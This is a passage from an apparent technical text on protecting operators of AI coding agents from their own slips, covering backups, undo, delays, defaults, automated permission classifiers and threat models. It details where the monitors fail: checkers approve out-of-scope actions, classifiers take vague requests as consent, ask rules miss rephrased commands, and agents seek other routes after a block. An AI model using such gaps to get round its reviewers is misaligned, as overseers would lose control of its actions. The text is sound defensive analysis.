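### Backups that outlive the original

A backup helps only if the error that destroys the data doesn't destroy the backup too. Grigorev's nightly snapshots disappeared along with the database, so he now also keeps copies that Terraform doesn't manage, in storage that retains earlier versions of each file.

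Keeping a second live copy of data does not make a deletion reversible. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter on how the company's engineers protect stored data, explains that replication passes a mistaken deletion on to every copy, probably before anyone can stop it. It also argues that a team can know its data is recoverable only by recovering it, and recommends automatic, continuous tests of the whole recovery process.

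Grigorev built such a test. At about three each morning, a program creates a new database from that night's backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. It runs a simple query that counts the rows in one table, then stops the database and deletes the previous day's copy. The stopped database also gives him a recent replacement that is ready to start. The query confirms that the table is readable, but a backup with half its rows missing could still pass. Comparing the count with the previous day's would catch the loss.

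### How undo can cause harm

Staging replaces many small decisions with one large one, but an operator can make the large one by habit too. After forty sessions without a problem, she may press "commit" as automatically as she once pressed "allow". The review could list deletions and changes outside the project first, and the harness could keep the old files for a few days after the commit. Nobody has tested whether operators read such a review more carefully.

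Undo can also destroy other people's work. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, the researchers reversed an agent's edit after someone else had edited the same file. Restoring the whole file erased the later work in all eight trials. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current one, removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged. In Git, when a colleague had added a commit on top of the agent's, stepping back by one commit removed the colleague's work from the branch and kept the agent's. The tests covered only edits made one after another, not simultaneous ones.

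The engineer could do similar damage while repairing her error. If she restores the whole production database from last night's backup, the deleted customer rows come back but this morning's orders disappear. It is safer to restore the backup as a separate database and copy only the deleted rows across.

A safety net may also make people less careful. Raskin promises that good undo lets people close their work "with reckless abandon". One clinician in Garrod and colleagues' review described ordering in a hurry and relying on the pharmacist to catch the errors. Google presents a similar effect as a benefit, saying that daily checks for corrupted data gave Gmail's developers the "courage" to change its storage code more than once a week. These are anecdotes, and it is unknown how much undo changes the behaviour of people who direct agents.

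Working faster is reasonable if undo covers the action. It becomes dangerous when people think undo covers more than it does, as Grigorev did with his snapshots. The interface can reduce that risk by stating the limits beside the button: "Undo restores files until 15:40. It does not recall emails."

### Setting the delay

A delay or retention period should depend on how long people take to notice their errors. A team can estimate this from its own logs.

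1. For each kind of action, record every reversal and the time since the operator could first see the result.
2. Ask operators about a sample of reversals soon afterwards, to separate errors from changes of plan.
3. Count how many of the errors each possible delay would have caught.
4. Lengthen the delay as long as the extra errors caught are worth more than the extra wait:

```
lengthen while  p × (extra share caught) × L > cost of extra wait
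```

As in the asking rule, *p* is the chance of an error and *L* is the loss it would cause. Spector and colleagues used the first three steps in a hospital, although their aim was to measure errors. They looked for orders that a clinician withdrew within 30 minutes and, within another 10 minutes, replaced with one that differed only in frequency, such as once a day instead of twice. Interviews confirmed that 130 of 151 such orders were errors. The last column below applies their timings to an invented action with a *p* of 0.001 and an *L* of $50,000.

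| Delay | Errors withdrawn by then | Share of the 130 | Worth of the last five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 78 | 60% | $30.00 |
| 10 minutes | 98 | 75% | $7.69 |
| 15 minutes | 121 | 93% | $8.85 |
| 20 minutes | 127 | 98% | $2.31 |
| 25 minutes | 130 | 100% | $1.15 |
| 30 minutes | 130 | 100% | Nothing |

If every five minutes of waiting costs $2, the best delay is 20 minutes.

The 100 per cent figure is misleading because the search ended at 30 minutes and missed every error that someone noticed later or not at all. In a study that Garrod and colleagues reviewed, staff cancelled orders and marked them as errors after a median of about 23 minutes (0.38 hours). A 20-minute delay would have been too short for at least half of those orders. To find late errors, a team should also check a sample of old actions that nobody reversed.

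A delay long enough to catch every late error would make the agent useless for urgent work. A short delay can catch errors that people notice quickly, while soft deletion and backups cover the rest. Google lists 15 to 60 days as common periods for soft deletion, and most of its data problems are found within 60 days. In its hardest recoveries, data had been disappearing slowly for weeks or months before anyone noticed. Recovering from such losses requires older backups.

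With an agent, the time allowed for undoing an action should start when the operator sees the result. If she is at lunch, the harness can hold an email until she has returned and had a minute to cancel it. A fixed retention period should be longer than her longest ordinary absence. Railway's 48 hours can be too short. If an agent deletes a database at six on Friday evening, the period ends at six on Sunday evening, before anyone is back at work.

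## Choosing defaults

Railway's 48-hour retention period is a default, a setting chosen in advance that applies even when nobody is at work. An agent has many defaults, and they determine what happens when the operator forgets a step, leaves the room or doesn't look at the screen. A good default protects her at those moments.

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper on computer security, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, recommends fail-safe defaults, meaning that a system should refuse access unless someone has granted it. This makes mistakes easier to notice. When someone forgets to grant access, the person who needs it can't work and soon reports the problem, whereas a forgotten prohibition can go unnoticed because everything still runs normally. The paper also requires that protection be easy to use, so that people routinely apply it correctly.

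People tend to keep a preselected option. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.68 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). If 40 per cent of people choose an option when they have to opt in, an effect of that size means preselecting it would raise the share to roughly 70 per cent. Results varied widely, with several studies finding no significant effect and two finding a negative one. Defaults worked better when people took them as a recommendation or as the status quo. None of the studies involved AI agents.

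### Where a session starts

The starting mode matters most to an operator who never opens the menu. Claude Code takes it from a command-line flag if there is one, otherwise from a settings file, and otherwise from the built-in default. According to Anthropic, a settings file inside a project can't switch on Bypass, and if the file specifies Bypass, the session starts in Manual. Opening someone else's repository therefore doesn't remove the operator's checks.

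According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex recommends letting the agent edit files in a folder that is under version control, and read-only access otherwise. The recommendation is more permissive where the operator can probably restore an old version.

The environment needs a default too. If each new session starts on the test copy instead of reopening the last connection, an engineer who forgets to choose will at worst change test data.

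Some defaults disappear when a team changes a related setting. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's classifier treats any host with "prod" in its name as sensitive until the team lists its own sensitive hosts. The list then replaces the name check, so a team that lists only two of its three production servers removes this protection from the third. An administrator who writes a new list of blocking rules also has to include the entry `$defaults`. Leaving it out discards every built-in rule in that list, including those on force pushes and production deployments. Both lapses leave the system more open than before, which Saltzer and Schroeder wanted to avoid. It would be safer to keep the built-in rules unless the administrator removes them by name.

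### What the agent can contact

An operator might ask an agent to run a test script, forgetting that the script emails real customers. If commands have no network access, the script fails and nobody gets an email. Codex blocks network access by default when it runs on the operator's own machine. In OpenAI's cloud, the agent's environment has internet access while it installs dependencies, then goes offline by default when the agent starts work.

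Switching off the network blocks a lot of ordinary work, so OpenAI uses a more selective default for its own staff. *Running Codex safely* describes a policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Claude Code's sandbox opens the network for one command at a time. The agent names the hosts it needs, and the classifier reviews them along with the command.

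The default for recipients should be stricter because nobody can recall a message that someone has read. In Vorwerck (2026), *Running auto mode in production*, an engineering manager at Garner Health describes configuring Claude Code not to approve Slack messages or emails automatically. An engineer at Nuro switches back to interactive mode when the agent reviews colleagues' code on his behalf. A harness could go further and leave the recipient blank, so that the agent only drafts the message and the operator must choose who gets it. The agent then couldn't send reports unattended unless the team set the recipients in advance.

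### When nobody answers

For a time in 2026, if a user left a question from Claude Code unanswered for 60 seconds, the program chose an answer and continued, according to *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again*, a user's guide to turning this off. Thariq, the Anthropic engineer who made the change, said users had complained about long jobs stalling on a question. Thariq apologised for not making it opt-in or listing it in the release notes, and added that the question tool was never meant as a safety gate, although some users had come to rely on it as one. The program has waited by default since early July.

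Waiting for an answer can stall a long job. In the same discussion, one user described leaving a job that should have run for hours and coming back to find it stuck on an early question. The harness can limit the delay by denying the unanswered action and letting the agent continue with other work. Claude Code does this for commands that would delete critical folders, such as the home directory. In Auto and Bypass modes, the terminal prompt counts down for two minutes and then denies the command. Pressing any key stops the countdown. After three such prompts go unanswered, the harness immediately denies further commands of this kind until the operator sends a new message. In November, Anthropic added a setting that denies every call that would otherwise wait at a prompt.

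The agent also needs a signal when nobody answers a question. A user's bug report on Cursor's forum, *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, describes questions that expired after anything from 44 seconds to three hours. The agent then received the same text as when a user deliberately skips a question, and proceeded as if the user had consented. Another report, *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, describes a question that timed out while the user was typing. The answer disappeared, but the panel stayed open and ignored anything submitted later. A harness should pause the timeout while the user types and send the agent a distinct "no answer" message if the question expires.

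### How long a decision lasts

Permissions should expire and prohibitions should last, so that an operator who forgets about either one is left with more control. Claude Code's Auto mode does this for permissions. If the operator tells the agent that a blocked action is allowed, her approval covers only that action unless she says it also applies to future ones.

Prohibitions typed in the conversation are less durable. When the user writes "don't push", the classifier rereads that message before each decision, so the prohibition is lost if the harness drops the message while summarising the conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a firm guarantee, and a harness could offer to store one as soon as the user types the prohibition.

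A crash or restart shouldn't give the agent more authority or revive work that the operator stopped. The July release notes for Claude Code list a fix for background sessions that stalled, restarted and reran a turn the user had cancelled with Escape. If an operator had cancelled the turn because she noticed a slip, the agent could have carried it out anyway. In November, Anthropic changed how cloud sessions move to another machine. If a session can't keep all its deny and ask rules, it now drops its temporary allow rules too, so the operator may have to approve some actions again.

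Repeating tasks raise the same problem. A Claude Code loop that sets its own pace now ends if the agent doesn't schedule the next round. Previously, a fallback would wake it. The new default limits what a forgotten loop can do, but it may also stop a useful overnight job, so the operator needs to be notified when a loop ends.

### When a strict default backfires

Before Auto became the default, Claude Code asked users to approve every file edit and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls that default "purposefully conservative", but many users had stopped relying on it. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active terminal users had a shell allow rule, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Users started 25 per cent of interactive sessions in Bypass. Anthropic also reports that 62 per cent of users had either used Bypass or clicked "don't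 ask again" for a shell command.

OpenAI saw similar workarounds among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that starts a second Codex agent with no sandbox or approvals.

A strict default can protect users less than a looser one if they switch it off more often. Suppose that, when on, a strict default stops 90 per cent of harmful actions and a looser one stops 80 per cent. If users switch off the strict one in 25 per cent of sessions and the looser one in 5 per cent, the strict default stops 67.5 per cent of harmful actions overall and the looser one stops 76 per cent.

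Those effectiveness figures are invented, and Anthropic's statistics don't prove that prompts drove people to Bypass. Anthropic recommends Bypass for isolated containers, so some of those sessions were probably reasonable. But Anthropic's statistics do show that this default held only weakly. Unlike a default pension plan, which a person accepts once, a prompt for every command interrupts the operator all day.

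### Automated review as the default

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began starting new Claude Code sessions in Auto on several of its plans. The harness now handles most actions in this order:

1. It applies the operator's allow, ask and deny rules, except for very broad allow rules.
2. It runs reads, and edits inside the working folder.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier.

The classifier has two stages. The first is fast, gives a yes or no, and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the same material before deciding. In Anthropic's tests of an early version, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees, and the second stage cut this to 0.4 per cent. But the second stage also cleared some dangerous actions that the first had flagged. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, this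 raised the share missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the operator. If the classifier gives no verdict, the harness denies the action.

The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with professional testers. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that this is better than constant approval prompts, but points out that 11 per cent still got through.

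### The flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in real use, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in Auto.

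These percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of which involved serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all 63. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 Auto sessions, including the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent, even though the two modes were equally safe.

Users also chose their mode, and many may have kept manual approval for the riskiest work. A cloud engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he leaves Auto and checks each call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. Such work offers more chances for production-level harm, which may bias the comparison in Auto's favor. There may also be a bias against Auto, because Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, so an Auto session may contain more actions that could go wrong.

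Using a model as the grader adds further uncertainty. If the grader treats a vague request as consent, as the classifier does, it will record a harmful action as requested and not count it. People could check for this by grading a sample without knowing which mode was used.

The main limitation for operator slips is that the comparison, like Zhong and colleagues' collection of reports, by definition excludes harm that the user explicitly asked for. A deletion caused by a mistyped server name therefore wouldn't appear in either figure.

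### Errors the classifier shares with the agent

A second model helps less if it makes the same errors as the first. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. "Clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they can't bias it toward approval, but both models still work from the same incomplete request.

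Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested this with 128 operations tasks whose wording deliberately left the limits unclear. One asked for the deletion of old experiment files without saying whose. Each product's checker reviewed its own agent's actions:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
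|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the three products blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones. Each product faced different actions, so the table can't be used to rank them. The tasks are also much harder than ordinary work, which partly explains why Claude Code's checker wrongly blocked 37 per cent here but 0.4 per cent of Anthropic's ordinary calls.

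Stronger checker models didn't solve the problem. With Claude Opus 5.5 as Claude Code's checker, misses on repeated decisions fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the model refused to answer at the second stage and the harness treats a missing verdict as a block. In another set of tasks, wrongly blocked actions rose from 23 to 134 out of 224. The fail-safe default worked as designed, but this many wrong blocks could send users back to Bypass.

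For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor the tools' output contained the rule that forbade the action. When the researchers added one sentence stating the limits, such as deleting only the user's own files in the development area, the checkers approved 8 to 26 per cent of the out-of-scope actions and wrongly blocked 2 to 3 per cent of the authorised ones. The agents then repeated the tasks with that sentence and proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

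The researchers took these sentences from the benchmark's answers, so they were always complete and correct. Sentences a team wrote itself would be less so. The result still suggests a useful default for preventing lapses. If the project's standing instructions limit clean-ups to the operator's own files in development, she doesn't have to remember to state that limit each time.

### The wider rollout and OpenAI's defaults

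Interactive terminal and VS Code sessions now start in Auto by default on every plan and provider. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would do the same the following week on three of its plans. Unattended runs with no chosen mode start in Manual, where the harness denies any action that needs approval but hasn't received it.

OpenAI's documentation from mid-2026 describes a different starting point for Codex:

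| Question | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews a risky action? | A classifier | The operator, unless she turns on automated review |
| Do commands have network access? | In the sandbox, only to approved hosts | No, unless the operator allows it |
| What if the automated reviewer fails? | The action doesn't run | The action doesn't run |
| Does an explicit request count? | It overrides most blocks | It can justify a high-risk action, but not a critical one |

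Codex relies first on its sandbox, whose limits apply regardless of the command. In an illustration by Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox. With automated review on, another agent checks the remaining 720 and denies seven. Codex then finds a safer way in four cases and stops to ask the user in three. The reviewer caught 90.3 per cent of synthetic cases of overreach, but this can't be compared with Anthropic's 89 per cent because OpenAI and Anthropic used different tests. Automated review was still optional in August, when Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026) described a new flag for turning it on.

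### Harm that the operator requested by slip

Automated review gives the least protection when a slip is precisely worded. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's classifier lets an action past most of its rules if the user's message "directly and specifically describes" it. A vague request doesn't count, and if the user wrote "test", the classifier has a reason to block a command on production. But if an engineer types "delete everything older than a month from the production database" when she means staging, her words can authorise the deletion. OpenAI's reviewer also approves some risky actions because the user explicitly requested them.

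Showing the reviewer an action's effects may help. Wu and colleagues tested Caper, which does this, on another set of 682 tasks, including 233 in which the user explicitly requests something that the state of the project shows to be dangerous. Harm occurred in 6.7 per cent of all the tasks with Caper and in 14.8 to 21.2 per cent with six other systems, but those averages also include attacks and errors by the agent. If deleting old production rows is sometimes a legitimate job, even a full report of the effects wouldn't reveal the engineer's slip, because the report would match her request.

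The team can keep the operator involved in these few actions without leaving Auto. An ask rule applies before the classifier and always produces a prompt, even when the operator has explicitly requested the action. The rule matches the command as written, so a differently phrased command might not trigger it. When that matters, Anthropic suggests using a script that inspects the whole command. For production deletions, that script could block the command until the operator has named the database herself.

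## Putting operator slips in the threat model

A threat model systematically lists what can go wrong, what would cause it, how likely it is and what safeguards exist. A team that thinks first of attackers will include stolen tokens and web pages with hidden instructions. If it also distrusts the model, it will add an agent that disobeys or makes things up. These threats don't include operator slips, such as when an engineer means to clean up the test database but sends the command to production.

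Safeguards against intruders and disobedient agents don't stop an operator's slip. Access controls accept the request because the operator's login is valid. A monitor that looks for disobedient agents doesn't flag the action because the agent is doing what the operator asked. An automated reviewer may even treat the mistaken request as consent.

A team that builds its threat model from published incidents can have the same gap. The OECD incident monitor's record of Grigorev's accident, *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data*, attributes the harm to the AI system's "use and malfunction", overreliance and weak safeguards. The record's text is AI-generated, and the OECD does not present it as its official view. It leaves out the state file he left on the old computer and the one that the agent swapped while he thought the clean-up was over. A team that copied this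 record into its threat model would list a malfunctioning agent but not a mode error.

### Where existing methods put the error

Several established methods already account for mistakes by authorised people. NIST, the US standards institute, wrote its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) for federal agencies. The guide sorts threat sources into adversarial, accidental, structural and environmental. Accidental sources are users and administrators who make errors in their everyday work. Assessors rate attackers by capability, intent and targeting. Those ratings don't apply to someone who meant no harm, so assessors rate accidental sources only by the range of their effects, from minimal to sweeping.

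NIST's examples are less helpful because none of its 18 sample events without an attacker involves someone giving a sensible command in the wrong place. A team has to add that event itself. Half of the 18 are earthquakes, fires, floods and storms. Three are errors by authorised users or administrators: putting sensitive information on a system not cleared for it, exposing such information, and setting privileges wrongly. The last describes the PocketOS token well.

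The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University (SEI, 2010) made "actions of people" the first class in its taxonomy of operational cyber risks. It divided this class into inadvertent actions, deliberate actions and inaction. Listing inaction separately is useful because a forgotten backup leaves no log entry.

IEC 62366-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's usability standard for medical devices (IEC, 2015), counts both correct use and use errors as normal use, and its process covers the risks of both. The process can identify abnormal use but does not assess it. A violation, such as switching off every approval prompt, might count as abnormal use. Excluding such violations would be a poor choice for agents, given how many Claude Code sessions start in Bypass. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for devices, is broader. According to the Johner Institute,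 a consultancy, it requires manufacturers to document misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour", whether intentional or not.

ACRP's *Device Use Error*, a glossary entry from an association of clinical researchers, gives the definition used by the FDA, the US medical device regulator. A use error is something the user does or fails to do that differs from what the manufacturer expected. Its result must also differ from what the user expected, must not come solely from a device failure, and must cause harm or be able to. The engineer's deletion fits this definition whether or not she was careful. Because the definition excludes only results that come "solely" from a device failure, a badly designed screen can share the blame.

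STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from control instead of from sources of threat. The analyst names the losses to prevent and then draws who controls what. Here the operator instructs the agent, the agent requests tool calls, and the harness runs or refuses them. Each control action can be unsafe in four ways:

| How a control action can be unsafe | Example | Likely error |
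|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The operator never tells the agent to leave the billing tables alone | Lapse |
| Giving it causes harm | She orders a deletion while connected to production | Mode error |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | She orders the migration before the backup has finished | Lapse or mistake |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | She leaves temporary administrator access on after the job | Lapse |

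The analyst then asks why the unsafe action could have seemed right, given the controller's assumptions about the system. The engineer assumed that the test database was selected. An agent also acts on assumptions about the system, so the analyst can ask the same questions about its tool calls and look for points where the agent's assumptions differ from the operator's. Grigorev's handover of the archive was one such point. Because STPA assigns no probabilities, a team can use it before a product exists, but a team with forty unsafe control actions gets little help in deciding which to fix first.

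### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these ideas legal requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. In the Act, "operator" means a provider, a deployer or another company in the supply chain, not the person at the keyboard.

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online text, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. Slips are certainly foreseeable, but the engineer may not be misusing her agent, since deleting old rows is one of its intended uses. The distinction hardly matters under *Article 9*, which requires risk management to evaluate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse.

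Under Article 9, providers should first reduce a risk through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for what remains, and also provide information and, where appropriate, training. This order suits slips, because training does little to prevent them. Providers must also test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set in advance.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires an interface that lets people oversee the system effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, override or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. Oversight is meant in particular to address risks that remain after the Act's other requirements are applied, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) identifies as Articles 9 to 13 and 15. The article thus treats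 the overseer mainly as a safeguard against the system. The Act guards against a single overseer's error most directly in remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though there are exceptions for police and border control.

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act comes closest to covering the engineer's case. It requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise when people interact with them, and backups or fail-safe plans may provide this resilience. Like NIST, the article treats these errors separately from attacks by unauthorised outsiders, which it covers in another paragraph.

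None of Articles 9, 14 and 15 applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted in July, sets the dates:

| System | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use, as listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because of the regulated product it belongs to, under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market before the relevant date | Only if its design changes significantly afterwards |
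| Intended for use by public authorities | Providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case |

The European Commission explains that the Act does not treat agents as a separate category, so these requirements apply to an agent only if it qualifies as high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants probably would, but one that tidies a company's databases probably wouldn't. The database agent's makers could still follow Article 9's order of remedies.

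### A template entry

To find entries for the threat model, a team can list the actions within the agent's scope that would be hard to undo, then check each one against the error types and the inventory of modes. Ten actions and five error types give fifty candidates, most of which the team can probably discard in an afternoon.

Each entry that survives needs nine fields. Here they describe the wrong-environment command, with invented details:

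| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Delete test rows older than a month |
| Error type | Mode error: the operator believes the session is on the test database |
| Trigger | Return from a break after a morning of production work; both connections look alike |
| Active mode | Auto; connected to production as billing-admin |
| Reach | 2,000,000 customer rows; the same login can turn off the nightly backup |
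| Chance of detection | Before the deletion: unknown, no prompt appears. Afterwards: likely within minutes, when customers complain |
| Recovery | Restore last night's backup beside the live database and copy the rows across; about four hours; last tested in March |
| Loss | $50,000 if the backup works; possibly the company if it doesn't |
| Owner | The platform lead, who can change what billing-admin is allowed to delete |

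The entry's owner should be someone who can change the conditions that lead to the slip. Naming the engineer as owner would turn the entry into a reminder to be careful. An entry whose trigger was "careless operator" would give the owner nothing to change, so Dekker's objection to "human error" would fully apply to it.

"Unknown" is an acceptable value. Teams can use it to mark what they still need to measure, whereas a guess will look like a finding to later readers of the table. The active mode should have its own field because the same slip can't change anything under a read-only login. Without that field, the team will average harmless cases of the slip with disastrous ones.

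NIST also has a scale for how relevant an event is, from "possible" up to "confirmed". An event is "confirmed" if the organisation has seen it itself and "expected" if peers or partners have seen it. This makes it harder to dismiss a wrong-environment deletion as something that only happens to other organisations.

### A worked estimate

Suppose a company has 50 operators who each give 40 consequential instructions a day, 250 days a year, and one instruction in 10,000 contains a slip about the target. Suppose also that operators catch 13.6 per cent of these slips at a prompt, that 5 per cent of instructions run under a login that can change production, and that the team can recover from 90 per cent of the damage.

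```
50 × 40 × 250          = 500,000 instructions a year
500,000 × 1/10,000     = 50      slips
50 × (1 - 0.136)       = 43.2    get past the prompt
43.2 × 0.05            = 2.16    reach production
2.16 × (1 - 0.90)      = 0.216   cause a permanent loss
```

The result is about one permanent loss every five years. On NIST's frequency scale, 50 errors a year is "high", 2.16 is "moderate" and 0.216 is "low", so the safeguards appear to have worked.

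Multiplying the factors like this is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. The 5 per cent, for example, is right only if slips are spread evenly across all instructions. But the engineer slips when she thinks she is on the test connection and is actually on the production one. Every such slip reaches production, so the factor is 1 instead of 0.05. That gives 43.2 × 1 × 0.10, or about 4.3 permanent losses a year, which is one every twelve weeks and twenty times the first answer.

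The other safeguards can fail together too. At PocketOS and in Grigorev's accident, the deletion also removed the most convenient backups. A false belief can also make the check at the prompt ineffective. This may have happened to Citigroup's trader, who saw a wrong figure that matched the number they had in mind. Each row in the table below keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Added assumption | Permanent losses a year |
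|---|---|
| All the safeguards fail independently | 0.2 |
| The slip itself selects the production login | 4.3 |
| The deletion also destroys every backup | 43 |
| The false belief also hides the error at the prompt | 50 |

Every row uses the same basic slip rate, yet the loss rate ranges from one in five years to about one a week. Whether operators slip once or twice in 10,000 instructions changes the loss rate by a factor of two, while the links between safeguards change it by a factor of more than two hundred.

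For each pair of safeguards, the team should check whether the event that defeats one also defeats the other. If it does, the team can change the safeguards so that one event no longer defeats both. Suppose the ordinary production login couldn't delete anything, and operators had to take out a separate deletion login that was active during 2 per cent of these slips. The estimate in the second row would drop from 4.3 to less than 0.1, whereas halving the number of slips would lower it only to 2.2.

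The 13.6 per cent figure comes from Anthropic's testers looking at a dangerous command that someone else had swapped into a prompt, not from operators who had made a slip themselves. An operator who has named the wrong database might do better if the prompt shows the name in capitals, or worse if it repeats the name she already has in mind. In a session that shows no prompt, the figure should be zero.

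The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) considers the probability of use errors very difficult to determine, and some errors impossible to anticipate until somebody watches people use the device. It therefore recommends that manufacturers rely more on the severity of the harm when deciding which errors to design out. By that standard, the slip in the engineer's entry needs a fix whatever the estimate, because its worst loss could end the company. The estimate is more useful for comparing two fixes than for deciding whether to make one.

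### Error rates from human reliability methods

The slip rate of 1 in 10,000 is invented. Engineers in nuclear power and other hazardous industries have tried to get better estimates with human reliability analysis, a way of estimating how often people will fail at a given task.

THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, is the classic method. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published its handbook for US nuclear regulators in 1983. An analyst breaks a task into steps, looks up a basic error probability for each, adjusts it for conditions such as stress, and combines the steps in a tree that includes chances to recover from an error.

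THERP also has a formula for dependence. If *N* is the chance that a second action fails on its own, its chance of failing after the first has failed is:

```
P(second fails | first failed) = (1 + k × N) / (k + 1)
```

The analyst picks *k* from a short list: 19 for low dependence, 6 for moderate, 1 for high and 0 for complete. With low dependence, the first failure brings the second with it in 1 case out of 20, and the other 19 behave as if the two were unrelated. For high dependence it is 1 case in 2. Using the 5 per cent scope factor as *N* fills the gap between the first two answers in the worked estimate:

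| Dependence | Scope factor | Permanent losses a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Low | 0.098 | 0.42 |
| Moderate | 0.186 | 0.80 |
| High | 0.525 | 2.3 |
| Complete | 1 | 4.3 |

Swain and Guttmann designed the formula for human actions, so applying it to a login goes beyond its intended use, and the dependence levels are judgements. Using it is still better than leaving dependence out, which assumes a level of "none" without considering whether that is right.

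HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, is quicker. J. C. Williams introduced it in the 1980s. The analyst matches the whole task to one of a few generic types, each with a basic error probability, and then multiplies for conditions that make errors more likely. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, and the analyst judges what share of the full effect applies:

```
error probability = basic rate × [(multiplier - 1) × share + 1] × ...
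```

A completely familiar, well-designed, highly practised task has a basic error rate of 0.0004. Poor system feedback can multiply that by up to 4, and having no obvious way to reverse an unintended action can multiply it by up to 8. If an analyst judges that the engineer's screen has half of the first effect and a fifth of the second, the multipliers are 2.5 and 2.4, and the rate becomes 0.0004 × 2.5 × 2.4, or 0.0024. That is 24 times the rate in the worked estimate and would mean 1,200 slips a year.

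The analyst judges what share of each effect applies. For the same screen, an analyst who applied a tenth of each effect would get about 0.0009, while one who applied both in full would get 0.0128, fourteen times as much.

The MIT course text's rough figure of 1 to 5 per cent per step is higher still. Calvin University's *Safety* gives the same range, but it is adapted from the MIT material, so it isn't an independent source. The figures differ partly because they count different things. Most errors in a step are typing errors and the like, and only a few of those would name the wrong database.

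Besides the spread, critics object that the basic rates draw heavily on expert judgement and on industrial work from before the 1990s, and that nobody has calibrated them on people who direct agents. They also object that the methods treat a person somewhat like a valve with a failure rate, and handle slips in fixed procedures better than mistaken plans. In a British exercise in the 1990s, Barry Kirwan and colleagues had 30 assessors use THERP, HEART or a third method on tasks whose real error rates were known. Roughly 70 per cent of the estimates came within a factor of ten. That is better than guessing, but an error of that size in either direction would put the 2.16 slips that reach production anywhere between 0.2 and 22.

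HEART's list of conditions may be more useful to a designer than its totals. In the example, the missing undo has the largest possible multiplier, but poor feedback contributes slightly more on this screen. A team can add undo and improve the feedback without trusting the total of 0.0024.

### Measuring instead of guessing

A team with its own logs can replace several of these numbers. The catch rate is a good one to start with, because the team can test it with seeded errors (errors planted on purpose). Airport security has done this for years, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reports them.

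For agents, a trial could run like this:

1. The team picks one error, such as a session connected to the wrong database, and builds a disposable copy on which it can do no harm.
2. It tells operators that it will plant errors over the coming months, but not when.
3. It plants them rarely, in the middle of ordinary work.
4. It records whether the operator stopped the action, and asks which database she thought it would affect.
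5. It tells her immediately afterwards, so that she doesn't act on false information.

Seeded errors need to be rare because people who expect errors look harder for them, as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers probably did. But rare errors produce little data. A team that plants two a week needs about a year to plant 100, and if operators stop 40 of those, the true rate could still plausibly be anywhere between 30 and 50 per cent.

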